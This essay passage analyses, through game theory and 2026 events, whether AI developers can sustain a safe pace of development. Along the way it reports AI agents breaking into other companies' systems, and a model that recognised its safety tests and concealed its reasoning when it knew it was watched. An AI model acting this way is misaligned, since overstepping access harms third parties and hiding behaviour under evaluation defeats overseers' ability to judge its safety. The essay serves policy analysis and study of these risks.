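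The experiment also lacks the shared danger that distinguishes Fudenberg and Koh's models. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones in any single round. The experiment is better evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking than that a threat could keep them to a safe pace.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player race with seven language models, mostly playing copies of themselves. The table shows how often five of these models, and people, chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column shows how much a player's later choices depended on the other player's previous move, measured as that move's share of the predictive weight in a statistical model that also included the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the risk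 and the round.

| | Unsafe choices | Weight of the other player's last move |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | 4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | 51% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | 43% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | 7% |
| **People** | 56% | 48% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended far less on what its opponent did. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in how it responded to the other player's last move, though it was much more cautious overall. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its opponent did the same, so Opus 5's apparent response to the opponent's last move is misleading, because that move mostly reflected the level of risk. Its choices fit the payoffs for two identical players, who earn slightly more by both choosing Unsafe when the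 risk is 10 per cent and far less when it is 90 per cent.

Pham and colleagues also tested two of the models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model took steadily more risks as the number of players rose, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

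When GPT-5-nano had no instructions about its attitude to risk, it chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent when leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading than in last place, but this may be because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead. In the models tested with a full range of such descriptions, going from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer's instructions could easily matter more than any threat from a rival.

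It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Pham and colleagues tested separately, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. To reliably carry out a threat that depends on who is ahead, a player has to be able to keep track of the race.

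### How far the theory applies to real developers

For their results on pacing, Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms, a known hazard and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed. Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes pacing harder.

An agreement among more firms holds only if each firm separately meets the condition for grim trigger, including the one with the most to gain from racing. At a hazard of 0.8, a firm with α = 2 prefers pacing, but a firm with α = 3 values pacing at 0.50 and racing at 0.56, so it would race even knowing that everyone else would follow. Having more firms also makes it harder to tell which one raced first, but firms don't need to know this to carry out a threat that everyone will race.

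Disagreement about the danger has the same effect. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.8 and its rival believes it is 0.3, the rival expects to do better by racing. Neither threats nor faster detection would change its mind, though evidence about the risk might. The firms in the model also consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. Developers who cared about the harm to everyone else would find a safe pace easier to sustain.

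Developers may also disagree about where the threshold is. In the model, both firms know exactly where it is, so any move above it is an obvious defection. Real developers would have to agree on which test results show that a system is safe enough. Like the sugar refiners, they might spend much of their effort deciding what counts as cheating.

An awkward result of treating the speed of safety progress, g, as fixed is that the agreement can fail when safety work slows. If g falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the lowest hazard at which firms will pace rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so two firms facing a hazard of 0.8 would start to race. Pacing now holds them back more, while racing is no more dangerous than before because the hazard is constant. Conversely, firms that paid for faster safety research would also make their agreement easier to keep.

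The model also leaves out learning about the hazard, which could make firms more or less willing to race. Suppose they think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3, where racing is the only equilibrium, or 1.2, where they would pace. If they race for one unit of time and nothing happens, the probability of the higher hazard falls from 50 to 29 per cent. Each further period without a disaster makes racing look safer. Warning signs such as near misses could have the opposite effect, but firms that pace along the threshold get no such evidence about what lies above it. Trial and error is a poor guide in either case, because a disaster would be the most informative outcome but would also end the game.

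Racing can also become more attractive as the danger grows. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk continues after firms stop developing. Stopping then protects them only from further increases in risk, so a high but constant hazard gives them no reason to stop. A higher background risk prolongs the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. A threat to start racing again would do little to deter such firms, since it works only if they have a future worth preserving.

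## What have AI developers done, and which mechanism does it resemble?

AI developers have mostly slowed down after something went wrong, and have copied some of each other's precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for common rules, so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones. None of the promises, pauses and proposals described below includes a threat to race forever if a rival breaks its word.

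### Promises and revisions

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to release a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient safeguards, and to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the policy did say which capabilities would require the fourth level, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. When a developer rewrites a promise, rivals can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is defecting.

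Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor that omits safeguards could then lose some of its advantage, as it would against tit for tat. But OpenAI does not have to relax its requirements, so nobody can count on the response. The clause also applies only once a system is released, so a rival can race in private without triggering it.

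### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

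OpenAI's first pause followed an accident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own, from 20 September to 1 October, and also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the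 next stage.

Amodei had meanwhile published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which set out a three-step plan for slowing down. He argued that this was necessary because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a more capable group of agents behaving as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage.

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
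2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that Amodei was right.

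In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was taking further steps of its own and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious setback.

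Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make little difference to the field if its rivals keep developing. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Threats, reciprocity and learning

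The table sorts these steps by what they depended on. Unconditional restraint means a developer acts regardless of what its rivals do. Conditional reciprocity means it responds to its rivals or asks them to join in. Revision after experience means it changes course because of its own results.

| Step | What it depended on | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's 2025 clause** | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Conditional reciprocity |
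| **Anthropic's February 2026 change** | Anthropic's own decision | Withdrawal of unconditional restraint |
| **July 2026 statement** | International tools that do not yet exist | Request for conditional reciprocity |
| **OpenAI's August and September pauses** | Its own safety and security problems | Revision after experience |
| **Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators** | Nothing its rivals did | Unconditional restraint |
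| **OpenAI's matching promise** | Anthropic's promise | Conditional reciprocity |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | Its own safety progress | Unconditional restraint |

Threatened punishment does not appear in the last column. A developer using grim trigger would have to announce in advance what it counted as a breach and say that it would never return to a safe pace afterwards. OpenAI's clause contains neither statement. Developers may privately expect that speeding up would lead their rivals to do the same, but rivals would often want to speed up anyway, so ordinary competition is not evidence of a threat. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay after Google's four releases, whereas a player punishing Google would have sped up.

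A developer also can't punish defection it doesn't see. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and proposes shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage.

Amodei's own theory of how developers influence each other, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is closer to adaptive learning. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They have learned from losing recruits under their old policy.

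However, the signal may be unreliable. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about a practice whether or not it affected their choice. The method also works best for precautions that attract recruits or customers, and a long delay to a new model may attract neither. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep DNA research from advancing faster than safety, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

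### Should one developer stop first?

In autumn 2026, people who agreed that AI might be catastrophic disagreed about whether a developer should stop while others continued. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed stopping unilaterally in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries should stop even if they expect the race to continue without them.

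Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he worries about what happens if it fails. The outcome would then depend on how carefully the remaining developers built their systems, which he calls Plan C. If the most careful companies had closed and the most careful employees had resigned, less careful people would be carrying out Plan C. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures that go well would come from Plan C.

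In his reply, Mowshowitz accepts that last argument, which he calls Alexander's strongest, and agrees that Plan C would suffer if every safety-minded developer stopped. But he doubts that this tells us much about smaller steps, since one resignation or one company's pause could raise awareness enough to help both plans. He also objects morally to helping build something that might kill everyone, and rejects the defence that somebody else would build it anyway.

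Much of the disagreement depends on how likely Plan C is to work. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent, and thinks a very well executed Plan C would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he found it extremely wild to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Someone who shares Habryka's view loses little by giving up Plan C.

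In a repeated game, SURA corresponds to unconditional cooperation, which does very badly against a player who always defects, unless the example changes that player's mind. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, proposed a position between the two, in which a developer should pause first and resume if the others do not follow. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent.

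Irving's proposal resembles tit for tat with a waiting period. Suppose two developers are both defecting, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9. One pauses for n rounds, which lowers its payoff by 1 in each of them. If its rival then follows, both earn 2 more per round than before the pause. If the rival does not follow, the first developer resumes. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is at least (1−δⁿ)/(2δⁿ), which is about 6% for a wait of one round and 93% for a wait of ten.

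| Rounds before the rival responds | Chance of following needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 93% |

A developer therefore loses little by testing a rival's intentions with a short pause, but a long pause makes sense only if the developer is already confident of those intentions. The figures probably understate the loss, because a developer that resumes after a failed pause may not regain its position.

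Irving also points out that a conditional pause requires a developer to act on ambiguous evidence. The developer has to decide whether its rival has paused too, and a lack of releases is weak evidence that it has. Suppose the developer at first thinks its rival is equally likely to have paused or to be still racing. A paused rival releases nothing, but a racing one also has a 70 per cent chance of releasing nothing in any six weeks. After six weeks without a release, the chance that the rival has paused rises only to 59 per cent. After 24 weeks, it is 81 per cent.

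Evidence can mislead in the other direction too. A rival that has stopped training might release a model it finished earlier, and the developer could mistake this for a refusal to pause. If the developer then resumed training, the rival would see that its own pause had not been matched and might resume as well. Waiting for clearer evidence reduces this risk but increases the developer's losses from pausing, as the table shows.

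### Defining a breach

Grim trigger requires developers to agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, and a developer using adaptive learning needs at least some measure of what its rivals are doing. OpenAI proposes capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Before passing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models.

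Perplexity is a precise number, but it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into pieces. In *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold while making its model much more capable. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

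Safety tests have a different weakness, which is that their results can be inconclusive. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model recognised that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If a commitment required a developer to stop after a failed test, both sides could argue about whether an inconclusive result counted as a failure.

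Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and compares this to the arms-control agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but an outside observer can't tell whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. It gives the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a better guide. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were much harder to detect from a distance.

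A waiting period may be easier to check than a rate of improvement. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to research future ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An inspector would mainly need to know when the model was finished and when researchers first used it. Developers would still have to agree on which models count as frontier models and, because Anthropic exempts safety work, which research counts as safety work.

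### Seeing a breach

Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag, which determines whether the threat of a renewed race can work. Amodei compares them to banking supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. In passages quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says they could check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to.

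There is some evidence that AI developers can measure how fast their models are improving. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure self-improvement, but a year-long comparison would not reveal a small breach within weeks.

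Developers have not given evaluators everything they promised. Mowshowitz says that evaluators have had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A rival also has reason to worry about who chooses the evaluators. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in which the companies agreed to have outside evaluators check their controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so a good report on one company might mean something different from a good report on another.

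Developers often disclose accidents late, and even an honest developer may not know that it has one to disclose. Google reported in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed 141,000 test runs.

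Permanent punishment would discourage disclosure, because a developer that expected its rivals to start racing forever after one admitted accident would have a strong reason to hide it. Developers have less to fear from reporting an accident if rivals punish them only temporarily or help fix the problem. Rivals also need the details to distinguish an accident from a deliberate breach before deciding how to respond.

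### Permission to agree

The sugar refiners met weekly to settle what counted as cheating. AI developers can't copy them freely, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise to slow down together could look like an agreement to limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The New Indian Express describes his proposal as an antitrust waiver that would let developers agree on limits.

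A joint threat raises a bigger legal problem than learning by example. Altman could match Anthropic's promise on evaluators after reading about it, without negotiating. A shared threat to race would require the developers to agree on how fast to go, what counts as a breach and how to respond. Under the White House accord, companies hold regular meetings to develop safety standards, where they can also discuss doubtful cases. But the permission to discuss safety practices may not cover an agreement on pace.

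Governments could make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every developer. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had also improved. A developer would then slow down because the law required it, whether or not it trusted its rivals.

### Would pacing protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the largest developers, which can afford the lawyers, would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that the officials in charge of a speed limit on AI development might misuse their power. The New Indian Express makes a related point, citing the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit. The concern is reasonable because the methods that sustain a safe pace can also sustain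 a cartel.

One reply is that a limit at the frontier holds back the leaders first, so a smaller company well below the threshold could keep advancing and catch up. This works only if the rules leave smaller companies alone until they reach the threshold, and if the leaders can't move it to suit themselves.

Amodei's proposals include some protection against capture. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to do the testing, and he would let American states pass stricter laws. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm their carelessness caused. Mowshowitz supports allowing stricter state laws and keeping companies liable, but he suspects that required risk reports would be easy to game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with a California law while keeping its own separate policy.

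Delay can also hurt people outside the industry. Tim Fist and Saif Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slower progress could postpone new medicines and other benefits. They conclude that the government should prepare now to pace AI, using measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out smaller than developers fear.

### Would pacing cede ground to China?

Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese developers, and a threat by those companies to race would give them little reason to slow down if they expected the American companies to race anyway.

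Amodei proposes slowing down while restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft or copying of American models. He says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. With a lead of that size, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it if Chinese developers kept their pace. Mowshowitz thinks the real lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

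The New Indian Express doubts that chip controls and cooperation are compatible. It cites a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and restricting its chips does not end it. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore do more for an agreement than export controls. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a US–China hotline for reporting incidents, which could be a start.

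In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how large a lead would have to be to pose that danger, or how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a short Chinese lead would do limited harm, American developers could take more risk in offering to cooperate.

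The objection is also weaker against a pause that both countries join. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause keeps explaining that China would stop training new models too, and that existing chatbots would keep running in both countries. The serious questions are whether China would agree and whether it would cheat. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the two countries to pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures to prevent cheating. The article says the proposal reads a bit like a fairy tale because it relies on leaders setting politics aside. Amodei's plan would begin with a joint ban on using AI to make biological weapons and work up through four levels to a full pause. Starting small would let each side learn whether the other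 keeps its word before much depends on it, though keeping an easy promise is only weak evidence that a government would keep a harder one.
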